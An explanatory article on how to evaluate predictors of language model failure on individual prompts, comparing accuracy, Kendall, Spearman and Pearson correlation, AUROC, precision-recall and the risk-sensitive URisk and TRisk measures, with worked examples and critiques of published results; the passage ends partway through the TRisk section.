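# How to Score Predictions of Language Model Failure on Individual Prompts

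## Predicting failure one prompt at a time

A failure predictor estimates whether a language model will answer a single prompt badly. A benchmark gives the model's average over many prompts, which may be enough for comparing two models. Deciding what to do with the next prompt requires an estimate for that prompt, before anyone has checked the answer. Researchers have built predictors from the wording of the prompt, the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, the model's internal activations and the model's own forecast of how it will do. They have also scored them in several ways, and a predictor that looks good on one score can look useless on another.

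In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tried to predict which problems a model would get wrong before it had written a word. They ran GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems at low reasoning effort. They sampled five answers to each problem and kept the most frequent one, and the model got 86.6% right. To predict the failures, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal activations near the end of the prompt, to a record of earlier successes and failures. The probe gave a randomly chosen success a better score than a randomly chosen failure about 78% of the time (an AUROC of 0.78), compared with 50% for guessing. At high reasoning effort, the model's accuracy rose to 92.0%, but the linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76.

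A predictor gives each prompt a score, which can be a probability, a yes or no, or a number that only ranks prompts. The outcome it tries to predict is the measured quality of the answer, recorded either as correct or incorrect or as a grade from 0 to 1. A model that samples its answers may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so Lugoloobi and colleagues also use a prompt's success rate, the probability that a newly sampled answer is correct.

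"Baseline" has two meanings here. A baseline predictor is another predictor, usually one that needs less compute, that scores the same prompts. In the mathematics experiment, question length alone reached an AUROC of 0.62 at low effort, and a linear model on weighted word counts reached 0.68, so the probe's gain over word counts was 0.10. A baseline system is whatever would have answered the prompt if nobody had acted on a prediction, such as a single model to which a company sends every prompt. Acting on a predictor's scores may not improve on the baseline system, even if the predictor outperforms every baseline predictor.

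A predictor can work from the prompt before the model generates an answer, or it can wait and inspect the answer too. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) includes instructions for both. In one, the predicting model sees the question and says yes or no on whether another, named model will respond correctly. In the other, it sees the question and the answer and gives a percentage. A predictor has more evidence after generation, because it can also look at the probabilities of the words in the answer or check whether several answers agree. But by then the system has already used the compute to generate every answer it drew, and the prediction can only keep a bad answer from the user. A probe on activations counts as a method that works before generation, although the model has to read the prompt.

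The easiest predictor to set up is the model itself. *RPRA* (2026) describes a test in which models saw only the query and predicted the score that a second language model, acting as judge, would give their response. Accuracy varied greatly across datasets. Reasoning models often did better, while smaller models typically did no better than random guessing and sometimes did worse.

### Where the task comes from

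The task is older than language models. *Query Performance Prediction using Relevance Judgments Generated by Large Language Models* (Meng, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) defines query performance prediction (QPP) as estimating how well a search system will serve a query without any human marking which documents are relevant. *Query Performance Prediction* (Arabzadeh, Meng and colleagues, 2024), a conference tutorial, traces the work back decades. Pre-retrieval methods use features of the query and the document collection. Post-retrieval methods also use the ranked list the system returns. Search engineers can use the predictions to choose between phrasings of a query, pick a system configuration, or decide how many documents human assessors need to see.

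Most of these methods return a single number. Meng and colleagues object that this number need not approximate any particular measure of search quality, so one can safely use it only to rank queries from easy to hard. Their own method has a language model judge each retrieved document for relevance, then computes any desired quality measure from those judgments.

When researchers transferred query performance prediction from search to generative models, they named the task prompt performance prediction. *PQPP* (Poesina, 2025) presents a joint benchmark of more than 10,000 queries for testing predictors of text-to-image generation and image retrieval. *Zero-Shot Pre-Retrieval Prompt Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (Bashir, 2026) applies the term to text. The search field has in turn shifted towards methods that suit neural retrieval and language models, according to *Introduction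 to the Special Issue on Query Performance Prediction* (Faggioli, Ganguly and colleagues).

Older methods that compare a query with the document collection can't be applied to language models, because a prompt comes with no collection. Methods that use only the words can still be applied, but they perform badly, as the results below show.

### One predictor in full

*VAP3* (variation-aware prompt performance prediction, 2025) is a good example because it describes every step. It circulates as an anonymous manuscript, with no visible peer review of its numbers.

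The input is a prompt p together with about nine rephrasings of it, v₁ to v₉, which a language model has written. VAP3 joins the prompt to each rephrasing in turn and feeds the pair to BERT, a text encoder far smaller than the models whose failures it is to predict. BERT turns the pair into a vector h. Two further layers turn the vector into a number between 0 and 1, and VAP3 averages over the rephrasings:

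μ(p) = average over i of σ(W₂ φ(W₁ h(p, vᵢ) + b₁) + b₂)

Training sets the weights W and the offsets b. The function φ adds non-linearity, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output μ(p) is the estimated probability that the language model will answer p correctly. This estimate comes before the answer, but it requires another model call first to produce the rephrasings.

Each training prompt carries a label y, which is 1 if the language model answered correctly and 0 if it did not. The loss on that prompt is

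−[y log μ(p) + (1 − y) log(1 − μ(p))]

On a prompt that the model fails, a predictor that gave a 60% chance of success has a loss of 0.92, and one that gave 90% has a loss of 2.30. VAP3 adds a second loss of the same form, computed on an altered copy of each training prompt. The copy keeps the original label, but the numbers that represent its words are shifted a small step ε in the direction that most increases the loss. The total is the ordinary loss plus λ times the loss on the altered copies. This is meant to keep typos and other trivial changes from affecting the predictions.

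The data come from PromptSET, which Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues built from two public question sets (*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, 2025). TriviaQA holds trivia questions with short answers, and HotpotQA includes questions that require facts from several documents. PromptSET has 11,469 questions with nine rephrasings each, and it labels every question and rephrasing by whether a language model's answer matched the expected answer. VAP3 uses the version rephrased by LLaMA 3.1, an open model from Meta, with 8,028 questions for training and 3,441 for testing.

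Each method labels prompts "answerable" or "not answerable". Recall is the share of correctly answered prompts that the method labelled answerable, and precision is the share of prompts labelled answerable that the model answered correctly. In its own forecast, LLaMA 3.1 labelled nearly every prompt answerable, with recall of 0.98 on TriviaQA and 0.94 on HotpotQA but accuracy of 0.47 and 0.17. The comparison also includes BERTPE, a predictor from the search literature that uses the same kind of encoder on one prompt at a time, without the rephrasings. Four measures of how specific a prompt's wording is, also from the search literature, had accuracies between 0.53 and 0.57 on HotpotQA, where random labels got 0.50. VAP3 has the highest accuracy on both question sets.

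That lead needs a check against the simplest baseline predictor of all, one that ignores the prompt and gives the same label every time. Its accuracy depends only on how often the model is right. The manuscript does not state that share, but it follows from the other figures. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, then the share of prompts that the model answered correctly is

(1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

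For VAP3 on HotpotQA, this gives a model success rate of 0.270 / 1.173, or 23%. A predictor that always forecasts failure would therefore be right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for VAP3.

| Question set | Predictor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share answered correctly | Accuracy of the better constant label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Model's own forecast | 0.170 | 0.115 | 0.942 | 11% | 0.89 |
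| HotpotQA | BERTPE | 0.710 | 0.217 | 0.594 | 11% | 0.89 |
| HotpotQA | VAP3 | 0.730 | 0.436 | 0.589 | 23% | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | Model's own forecast | 0.466 | 0.458 | 0.980 | 45% | 0.55 |
| TriviaQA | BERTPE | 0.648 | 0.611 | 0.644 | 46% | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | VAP3 | 0.693 | 0.746 | 0.819 | 67% | 0.67 |

The sixth column holds a further problem. If all the rows described the same answers to the same prompts, the implied share would be the same in every row of a question set. It isn't. The rows that imply 11% on HotpotQA match, digit for digit, figures that Razavi and colleagues had already published, while VAP3's row and the random row both imply 23%. The likeliest explanation is that the manuscript reprints old results next to new ones computed on different labels or a different selection of prompts. In that case VAP3's margin over BERTPE says very little about the value of adding rephrasings.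 (One more row, for a plain BERT classifier on HotpotQA, reports an F1 of 0.360 that its own precision and recall cannot produce.)

VAP3's predictions still carry some information, even though they are less accurate than the constant predictor's. Its figures imply that, in every thousand HotpotQA prompts, it correctly labels 136 as answerable and 594 as failures, misses 175 failures and raises 95 false alarms. The constant predictor labels every prompt a failure, so it catches all 770 failures and raises 230 false alarms, but it can't distinguish the prompts a model will answer correctly from those it won't. The model succeeds on 44% of the prompts that VAP3 labels answerable, compared with 23% of prompts picked at random.

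The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), reverses the ranking on HotpotQA because a predictor that never labels a prompt answerable has a recall of zero. But a trivial predictor can also win on F1. On TriviaQA, labelling every prompt answerable would score about 0.80, given the share of answerable prompts implied by VAP3's results, while VAP3 scored 0.78.

### Reading the prompt's own probabilities

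Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, dispense with rephrasings and with activations. They use only the probabilities that a language model assigns to the words of the prompt as it reads them, on the hypothesis that a model which finds the input strange is more likely to misread it. Their basic quantity is surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of a token's probability given the tokens before it (a token is a word or a piece of one). A token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. They add three more quantities:

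- entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its expectations about the next token;
- a version of surprisal with a penalty for widely spread expectations;
- the amount by which each token helps to predict the one after it.

A logistic regression or a small neural network takes the mean and maximum of each quantity over the sentence and returns a probability of error.

The test tasks ask a model to tell figurative from literal language, for instance whether "Washington" means the city or the US government. On DICE, a set of idioms, the small neural network reached an F1 of 41.3 (out of 100) at finding Llama-3.1-8B's errors. Given only the sentence's average log probability, the same network scored 0. With logistic regression, the two scores were much closer, at 27.7 and 22.8. Features computed on the idiom itself raised the network's score to 50.0, but they require someone to mark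 the idiom in advance, and ordinary prompts don't have the difficult phrase marked.

F1 here treats failures as the positive class, while VAP3's F1 treats successes as positive, so the two are not comparable. Some of these results also seem to come from constant predictors. A score of 0 means that the classifier caught no failures, most likely because it never predicted one. On ConMeC, a set of metonyms, every baseline and the sentence-level features score 98.9 for Llama-3.2-1B with either classifier. A predictor that always predicts failure has an F1 of 2e/(1 + e), where e is the model's error rate, which gives 98.9 when the model gets about 98% of the items wrong. If that is what happened, the score depends only on the model's error rate and doesn't show whether the predictor can tell failures from successes.

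### What a prediction is for

A system that predicts a bad answer can abstain, send the prompt to a stronger model, rewrite the prompt, or ask a person. A team testing a model can also use the predictions to choose which prompts to try. On HotpotQA, VAP3 missed 175 failures and raised 95 false alarms per thousand prompts, and the consequences of each kind of mistake depend on how the predictions are used.

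If the system abstains when it predicts failure, a false alarm turns a user away needlessly, and a missed failure produces a wrong answer that somebody may act on. Missed failures matter far more in a clinic, though perhaps neither error matters much in a quiz app. If a stronger model takes over the predicted failures, a false alarm costs the difference in price, and a missed failure gives the user the same answer as the baseline system. Rewriting the prompt is riskier, because a false alarm can spoil a prompt that would have worked. Razavi and colleagues give a case in which LLaMA 3.1 correctly named Wayne Knight as the actor who played Newman in *Seinfeld*, but answered "Jerry Seinfeld co-star" when the question was lightly reworded.

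A human reviewer has a fixed number of hours. With VAP3, the reviewer would get 689 of every thousand prompts, which hardly reduces the work, so the order of those prompts matters more than their labels. Testers also work from the top of the list, so they lose little if the predictor is poor on prompts they never reach. Accuracy gives missed failures and false alarms equal weight in all of these settings.

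## What correlation measures and what it misses

Some predictors only rank prompts, so they produce no labels whose accuracy could be measured. Correlation can still evaluate them by comparing their scores with the outcomes over a set of prompts. It is high when prompts with better scores tend to have better outcomes. *An Analysis of Variations in the Effectiveness of Query Performance Prediction* (Ganguly, Datta and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the generally accepted way to judge a predictor of search quality. Researchers run a search system on a set of queries, grade each list of results, and correlate the grades with the predictor's scores.

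An example with eight prompts shows how the usual correlation coefficients behave. Suppose we have sampled thousands of answers to each prompt, so we know the model's success rates precisely. (With only one answer per prompt, chance would limit the correlation that even a perfect predictor could achieve.) Two failure predictors, A and B, rank the prompts from most to least likely to succeed.

| Prompt | Success rate | Place in A's order | Place in B's order |
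|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.95 | 1 | 2 |
| P2 | 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| P3 | 0.80 | 3 | 4 |
| P4 | 0.70 | 5 | 3 |
| P5 | 0.60 | 6 | 6 |
| P6 | 0.50 | 7 | 5 |
| P7 | 0.30 | 8 | 8 |
| P8 | 0.05 | 4 | 7 |

A makes one large mistake by putting P8, which the model fails 19 times out of 20, in fourth place. B swaps four pairs of neighbouring prompts, and each swap is a small mistake.

### Kendall, Spearman and Pearson

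Kendall's tau counts pairs of prompts. A pair is concordant if the predictor puts the two prompts in the same order as their outcomes, and discordant if it reverses them. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n prompts, and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Eight prompts make 28 pairs. Predictor A reverses four of them because it puts P8 ahead of P4, P5, P6 and P7. Predictor B also reverses four, one for each swap. Both have a Kendall's tau of (24 − 4)/28, or 0.714, so someone who saw only that number would call the two predictors equally good.

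Spearman's coefficient depends on d, the distance between a prompt's predicted place and its true place:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A puts P8 four places too high and P4 to P7 one place too low, so the squared distances add up to 20 and ρ is 0.762. B has all eight prompts one place out, which adds up to 8 and gives 0.905. Squaring makes one long error cost more than several short ones. (Scaled rank error, a measure that gives each query its own value, uses these distances without the squares.)

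Neither coefficient depends on where in the list the error falls. A predictor with the order P2 P3 P4 P5 P1 P6 P7 P8 would get the same results as A, 0.714 and 0.762. That predictor rates the easiest prompt too low, which might lead somebody to check it unnecessarily, while A rates a nearly hopeless prompt above four better ones.

Pearson's coefficient uses the values themselves. If x is the predicted score and y the outcome, with means x̄ and ȳ, then

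r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Pearson's r reaches 1 only when the points lie on a rising straight line. It depends on the predicted values as well as their order. If each predictor assigns the eight true success rates to the prompts in its own order, A gives P8 a 70% chance of success, and r is 0.59 for A and 0.87 for B. The gap is wider than with Spearman's coefficient because P8 lies furthest from the mean success rate of 0.60, and points far from the mean affect r most.

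A single outlier can decide which of two predictors has the higher Pearson correlation. *On Correlation to Evaluate QPP* (Mothe, 2023) reports an example with about a hundred web search topics. Two of the predictors used the scores that BM25, a standard keyword-matching method, gives to the documents it retrieves. One took the highest score and the other took the standard deviation of the scores. The highest score had the higher Pearson coefficient (0.294 against 0.232), but the standard deviation had the higher Spearman and Kendall coefficients. Removing one topic, number 463, raised the standard deviation's Pearson coefficient to 0.339, which put it ahead of the highest score, and changed its rank coefficients by less than 0.01.

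Neither lead was strong evidence, because with a hundred topics a correlation of this size has a standard error of about 0.09, which is larger than the original gap between the two predictors. Mothe recommends plotting the data and illustrates the point with Anscombe's quartet, four invented data sets that all have a Pearson correlation of 0.816. One is a noisy line, another is a smooth curve, the third is a perfect line except for a single outlier, and in the fourth a single outlier creates the whole correlation.

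### AUROC, and what counts as a failure

When outcomes are simply correct or incorrect, researchers usually report AUROC. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) writes it as a count over pairs, each made of one failure and one success:

AUROC = (pairs in which the failure has the worse score) / (failures × successes)

This version gives no credit for ties. The more common convention gives half a point for each tie, so a predictor that assigns every prompt the same score gets 0.5, the same as guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the scores are informative but tend to rank prompts in the reverse order.

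To compute AUROC on the eight prompts, somebody has to decide how low a success rate counts as failure.

| Prompts counted as failures | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| P8 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| P7, P8 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| P6 to P8 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| P5 to P8 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| P4 to P8 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

B scores higher than A until the pass mark rises above 0.70, at which point A's score becomes perfect. The score counts only pairs in which one prompt passes and the other fails. Once P4 to P7 count as failures along with P8, the order among them no longer affects the score, so A's one mistake isn't counted.

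A probe's score can depend heavily on how failure is defined. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, where some of the reasoning the model was given contained planted errors. The probe's AUROC for detecting whether the reasoning contained a planted error was 0.993. For predicting whether a planted error would turn a correct final answer into a wrong one, the AUROC at the same layer was 0.53. The first task could fairly be called error detection, but its score would be badly misleading as a measure of failure prediction.

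An alarm can also have a perfect AUROC but come too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) compares alarms that can go off while a model is still writing. On 26 failures by the language model Apertus, a rule based on the response-length cap had an AUROC of 1.000 but scored 0 for early warning. Two probes on the model's activations also reached 1.000, with early-warning scores of 0.58 and 0.99. Even random alarms had an AUROC of 0.915, presumably because failing responses run long and give them more chances to go off.

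### The same order with different decisions

Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores, so they stay the same if the scores change but their order doesn't. This matters when a system compares a score with a threshold, because the result depends on the score's value.

If a system uses B's scores above and declines to answer when the predicted chance of success is below 0.5, it declines P7 and P8, the two prompts that the model usually gets wrong. Squaring all of B's scores preserves their order, so tau, Spearman's coefficient and AUROC stay the same, but the system now declines five prompts, including P3, which the model gets right 80% of the time. Pearson's r does change, because squaring is nonlinear, but it rises from 0.87 to 0.89. Halving the original scores instead leaves even Pearson's r unchanged, because a change of scale doesn't affect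 it, yet the system declines all eight prompts.

Predictions can therefore correlate fairly well with outcomes and still be poor estimates of them. *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction* (Chifu, Déjean and colleagues, 2025) combined eight predictors of search quality in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. On a set of 249 queries, the forest's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.49 with the measured quality, about as high as the best single predictor's. They were off by 0.167 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the mean quality was 0.511. Correlation also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, so calibration needs separate scores.

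Two predictors can have nearly the same typical error but differ in how well they rank cases. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used 56,143 records from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, to predict the average performance of a whole configuration (a model, its size, a task and the number of worked examples in the prompt). This is easier than predicting performance on a single prompt. On a random split of the records, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network had practically the same typical error, 0.050, but the trees ranked configurations within a task better, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.67 against 0.61.

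On a harder split, where the test pairs of model family and task did not appear in training, the neural network had the smaller error (0.074 against 0.095 for the boosted trees), but the trees had a slightly higher tau (0.48 against 0.47). Ye and colleagues traced the disagreement to a few very large errors by the tree-based methods, which greatly increase squared error but barely affect rank correlation. They recommend the neural network for predicting exact values and the trees for ranking. The models in the study date from 2020 to 2022, but the cause of the disagreement does not depend on their age.

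### When failures are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of successes. If a model fails on 1% of 10,000 prompts, the detector catches 80 of the 100 failures and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 successes. Of its 1,070 alarms, 80 are correct, or about 7.5%.

Neither those two rates nor AUROC depends on how common failures are, so this detector's AUROC would be 0.85 at any failure rate. But the share of its alarms that correctly predict a failure changes with the failure rate.

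| Failure rate | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 84% | 98% |

The range of failure rates in the table is realistic. *How Language Models Fail* (2026), which predicts wrong answers from uncertainty in the model's written reasoning, reports failure rates from 5% to 84% across experiments. The paper's main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. Failures are the positive class, so precision is the share of predicted failures that are actual failures.

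This measure responds to false alarms when failures are rare, but a random predictor's expected area is roughly equal to the failure rate. An area of 0.60 would therefore be excellent where 5% of answers are wrong and worse than guessing where 84% are, so researchers should report the failure rate with the area. The failure rate can also depend on which cases researchers exclude. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025) excludes every case in which the model gave no valid final answer, although a user would probably count those as failures.

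A detector with a decent AUROC can still raise many false alarms at the threshold a user needs. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) reports a detector for a type of failure it calls support failure, with a mean AUROC of 0.780 over 29 test settings. To catch 90% of the failures, the detector also had to flag 54% of the cases that weren't failures. A classifier that used only the question, before any answer existed, had an AUROC of 0.649 and had to flag 72% of them. If 1% of cases were failures, fewer than 2% of the better detector's alarms at that threshold would be correct.

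The probe on GPT-OSS-20B also had an AUROC of 0.78, but it would not necessarily raise as many false alarms. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those nobody would use, and two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a great deal at any one threshold.

### One predictor, many correlations

A correlation depends on the prompts, the system and the measure of quality in the test, as well as on the predictor. If P8 is removed from the example, A orders the remaining seven prompts perfectly and its tau rises from 0.714 to 1, while B's tau stays at 0.714. A's ranking would therefore look perfect on a test set that happened to contain no hopeless prompt.

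Most of the evidence on how much a predictor's correlation varies with the test setup comes from research on search. Ganguly and colleagues tested seven predictors of search quality on 249 queries, using three retrieval methods and four quality measures. One predictor, AvgIDF, averages the rarity of the words in the query. With BM25 as the retrieval method, its Pearson correlation was 0.50 with average precision, which reflects the whole ranked list, but 0.25 with the share of relevant documents in the top ten. Its correlation with average precision ranged from 0.38 to 0.52 across the three retrieval methods.

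The leading predictor also depended on which correlation coefficient was used. NQC is based on the spread of the top documents' retrieval scores. With BM25 and average precision, AvgIDF was well ahead of NQC on Pearson's coefficient (0.50 against 0.36), but NQC was slightly ahead on Spearman's (0.46 against 0.45).

Datta, Ganguly and colleagues measured how much rankings of predictors agree when the measure of search quality changes, in *On the Feasibility and Robustness of Pointwise Evaluation of Query Performance Prediction* (2023). They ranked seven predictors by Kendall's tau, once for each quality measure, and then correlated the rankings with one another. The lowest correlation was 0.328. They propose scoring each query separately instead. They divide the predictor's score by a constant to bring it into the range from 0 to 1, then subtract the distance between the result and the measured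 quality from one. With this method, the rankings agreed perfectly in most comparisons.

That stability may make the method look better than it is. If the constant is so large that every prediction falls below the measured quality, the predictor with the highest average score wins under every measure of quality, even if its scores bear no relation to the outcomes. The rankings would then agree perfectly, but their agreement would not be evidence that they were correct. Datta and colleagues find that their results broadly match the ordinary correlations, which is evidence against the most extreme version of this problem.

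The choice of test collection seems to matter even more than the search method. Chifu and colleagues found that UQC, another predictor based on the spread of retrieval scores, had a Pearson correlation of 0.41 with BM25's results on one collection of news and government documents. The correlation was 0.38 on a second collection and 0.18 on a third, and there was no significant positive correlation on MS MARCO, a set of web search questions. Across all their predictors and measures, the collection accounted for about 41% of the variation in the correlations and the search method for about 2%.

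On some collections, though, the search method makes a large difference. *On the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction for Neural IR* (Faggioli, Formal and colleagues, 2023) tested nineteen predictors on seven traditional and seven neural search systems. On a set of 43 questions that resembled the neural systems' training data, the mean Pearson correlation was 0.38 for the traditional systems and 0.13 for the neural ones. The predictors worked worse on the newer systems, which an engineer would most likely want to deploy.

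None of these experiments involved a model that writes answers, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The instability probably does, since the linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B did much worse when only the reasoning effort changed. A correlation from one test set is weak evidence about the correlation on the next, and a difference of a few hundredths between two predictors is almost no evidence of how they will compare there.

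### Where the order is enough

One good reason correlation is still used is that it doesn't require anyone to specify how much harm a missed failure does. A researcher who publishes a general-purpose predictor usually doesn't know this. A hospital and a quiz app developer can both use the same coefficient and apply their own estimates of harm later.

Rank correlation also allows comparisons between predictors on unrelated scales without converting their scores. Surprisal is measured in bits, a probe returns a weighted sum, and many search predictors return numbers with no upper limit. To measure the distance between these numbers and an outcome, a researcher first has to convert them to a common scale, and the choice of conversion can determine the result.

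Levels and thresholds don't matter when people use only the order of the predictions. If reviewers check prompts from most to least suspicious, halving or squaring every predicted probability doesn't change the order in which they check them. If the reviewers are equally likely to stop after any number of prompts, the average number of failures they find increases linearly with AUROC. With P7 and P8 as the failures, that average is 1.5 for A and 1.875 for B, which is the highest possible for any order.

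But a reviewer often knows roughly how many prompts there will be time to check, and then the average over all stopping points is the wrong measure. With time for two prompts, a reviewer who follows predictor A checks P7 and P6 and can expect 1.2 failures if the model answers each once. A reviewer who follows predictor B checks P7 and P8 and can expect 1.65, although A and B have the same Kendall's tau.

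## Measuring losses against a baseline

A change to a search engine can improve results on average but make them much worse for some queries. A common example is query expansion, in which the engine runs a query, adds words from the top documents to it and searches again. The added words help find more relevant documents if the top documents were about the right subject, but otherwise they take the search further off topic. Wang, Bennett and Collins-Thompson (2012) observed in *Robust Ranking Models via Risk-Sensitive Optimization* that new ranking models often made many queries worse while improving the average, and they trained models to avoid such losses.

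Risk-sensitive measures compare a system with a baseline system, query by query, and count losses more heavily than gains. They score systems, so they need adapting to score failure predictors. They can be used outside search, as the eight prompts can illustrate. Suppose a company uses the model with the success rates already given for P1 to P8, and could replace it with model X or model Y. We again know each model's success rates from thousands of answers.

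| Prompt | Current model | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| P2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| P3 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| P4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| P5 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| P6 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| P7 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| P8 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Both replacements raise the mean by the same amount. Y does no worse than the current model on any prompt, but X usually fails on P3, which the current model usually gets right.

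### URisk

Let r be the new system's score on a query and b the baseline system's score on the same query. Over c queries, the mean gain G and the mean loss L are

G = (1/c) Σ max(0, r − b)

L = (1/c) Σ max(0, b − r)

G − L is the ordinary difference between the two systems' averages. URisk subtracts the mean loss another α times:

URisk = (G − L) − αL = G − (1 + α)L

The evaluator sets α to zero or any positive number. At α = 0, URisk is the difference between the averages. At α = 1 a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size, and at α = 5 it counts six times as much. The baseline scores 0 against itself at every α, so a negative URisk means the evaluator should keep the baseline.

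Model X has a mean gain of 0.175 and a mean loss of 0.075. Its URisk is 0.10 at α = 0, 0.025 at α = 1 and −0.275 at α = 5. Model Y has no losses, so its URisk stays at 0.10 for every α.

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared queries, used URisk in its 2013 web search track. *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview* (Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues, 2014) reports that 11 groups submitted 27 runs to the risk-sensitive task (a run is one system's results for all 50 queries). The baseline already expanded each query with 20 terms from the top 10 documents and filtered out spam. The guidelines, in Microsoft Research's *TREC Web Track 2013* (2012), required three runs from each group, tuned for α = 1, 5 and 10. In both documents, the formula has a minus sign in front of losses that are already negative, so implementing it as printed would reward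 a system for its losses.

One of the runs, wistud.runD, came from TU Delft, and its description mentions no special treatment of risk. The other two came from Microsoft Research, which used query expansion and tuned msr-alpha1 for α = 1 and msr-alpha10 for α = 10. TREC's *Web Track results* give the URisk of wistud.runD for several measures of search quality. The table below uses NDCG@20, which scores the first 20 results from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant pages near the top.

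| Run | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | Mean gain | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wistud.runD | 0.0568 | 0.0103 | −0.1753 | −0.4074 | 0.103 | 0.046 |
| msr-alpha1 | 0.0058 | −0.0111 | −0.0783 | −0.1623 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| msr-alpha10 | 0.0034 | −0.0137 | −0.0817 | −0.1668 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

TREC published only the four URisk scores, but the last two columns can be calculated from them. URisk is linear in α with slope −L, so any two scores determine the line. For wistud.runD, the score falls by 0.4642 as α goes from 0 to 10, which gives a mean loss of 0.0464. Adding this loss to the score at α = 0 gives a mean gain of 0.1032.

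The gains of wistud.runD are thus 2.22 times its losses, and its URisk reaches zero when 1 + α equals that ratio, at α = 1.22. The run is better than the baseline if a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, but worse if it counts three times as much. The two Microsoft runs have much smaller losses and score better than wistud.runD when α is above about 1.8, but at that point all three runs score below zero and are therefore worse than the unchanged baseline.

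The run tuned for α = 10 also did slightly worse than the run tuned for α = 1, both at α = 10 and on the quality measure that Microsoft had optimised. With only 50 queries, these differences may well be due to chance, but there is no sign that tuning for a high α protected new queries.

URisk doesn't depend on how the losses are spread across queries. The losses of wistud.runD add up to 2.32 over the 50 queries. In principle, that total could come from three queries whose scores fell almost to zero, or from 23 queries that each lost about a tenth of a point.

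### TRisk

A negative URisk on 50 queries could also be bad luck in the choice of queries. Dinçer, Macdonald and Ounis, in *Hypothesis Testing for the Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Retrieval Systems* (2014), therefore divide URisk by its standard error. Let x be a query's contribution to URisk, which is r − b for a gain and (1 + α)(r − b) for a loss. URisk is the mean of the x values. If s is their sample standard deviation, then

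TRisk = URisk / (s / √c)

At α = 0, this is the ordinary paired t statistic. With 50 queries, a value above 2 or below −2 is significant at the 5% level. With eight queries, the threshold is about 2.36.

Models X and Y have the same URisk at α = 0, but X's TRisk is 0.91 and Y's is 3.74. Y's gains are small and fairly even, so they would probably reappear on another eight prompts of the same kind. X's gains are larger, but its loss on P3 makes the average much less certain.

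Dinçer and colleagues applied the test to eight of the best runs from TREC's 2012 web track. At α = 0, four runs were significantly better than the baseline, and the test was inconclusive for the other four. At α = 10, the test was inconclusive for the first four, and the other four were significantly worse than the baseline. Only the weight on losses had changed. A team that wants a significant result could get one by choosing a low or high α, so it should fix α before looking at the data.

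The paper also goes too far in concluding from the positive results that the four better runs are very likely to do no worse than the baseline on any given query. A t test on a mean can't support that. On two queries, one of the four runs, uogTrA44xi, had losses that Dinçer and colleagues themselves classed as significant.

The opposite problem is that TRisk can't detect a single severe loss. If a system does worse than the baseline on just one query, its TRisk can't fall below −1, however large the loss or α, because the loss raises the standard error along with the penalty. For model X, URisk falls from −0.275 to −0.65 as α goes from 5 to 10, but TRisk only falls from −0.58 to −0.76. For the same reason, a system tested on 50 queries needs losses on at least four of them before TRisk can be significantly negative. This limit is reasonable for a test of the average over all possible queries,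 but it makes TRisk a poor way to look for rare, severe failures.

Dinçer and colleagues worried that the extra weight on losses might make the standard error wrong, so they checked it with the jackknife. This method leaves out each query in turn, recalculates URisk, and estimates the standard error from how much the results vary. Over all 48 runs submitted in 2012, the two estimates agreed to three decimal places. They had to agree. URisk is a mean, and leaving one value out of a mean shifts it by (x̄ − x)/(c − 1), where x̄ is the mean of all the values. Substituting that into the jackknife formula

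SE² = ((c − 1)/c) Σ (estimate without one query − mean of those estimates)²

gives s²/c, the square of the ordinary standard error. The check would have come out the same for any data at all, so it isn't evidence that the t test is valid.

Benham, Moffat and Culpepper ran a better check in *On The Pluses and Minuses of Risk* (2020). They drew 10,000 random resamples of one run's query scores and recalculated URisk for each, counting losses double. The results closely followed a normal distribution, as the t test requires. But the check covered only one run at a low α, and weighting a few losses more heavily would make the distribution more lopsided.

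To find the individual queries responsible for the risk, Dinçer and colleagues divide each query's contribution by the standard deviation:

TR = x / s

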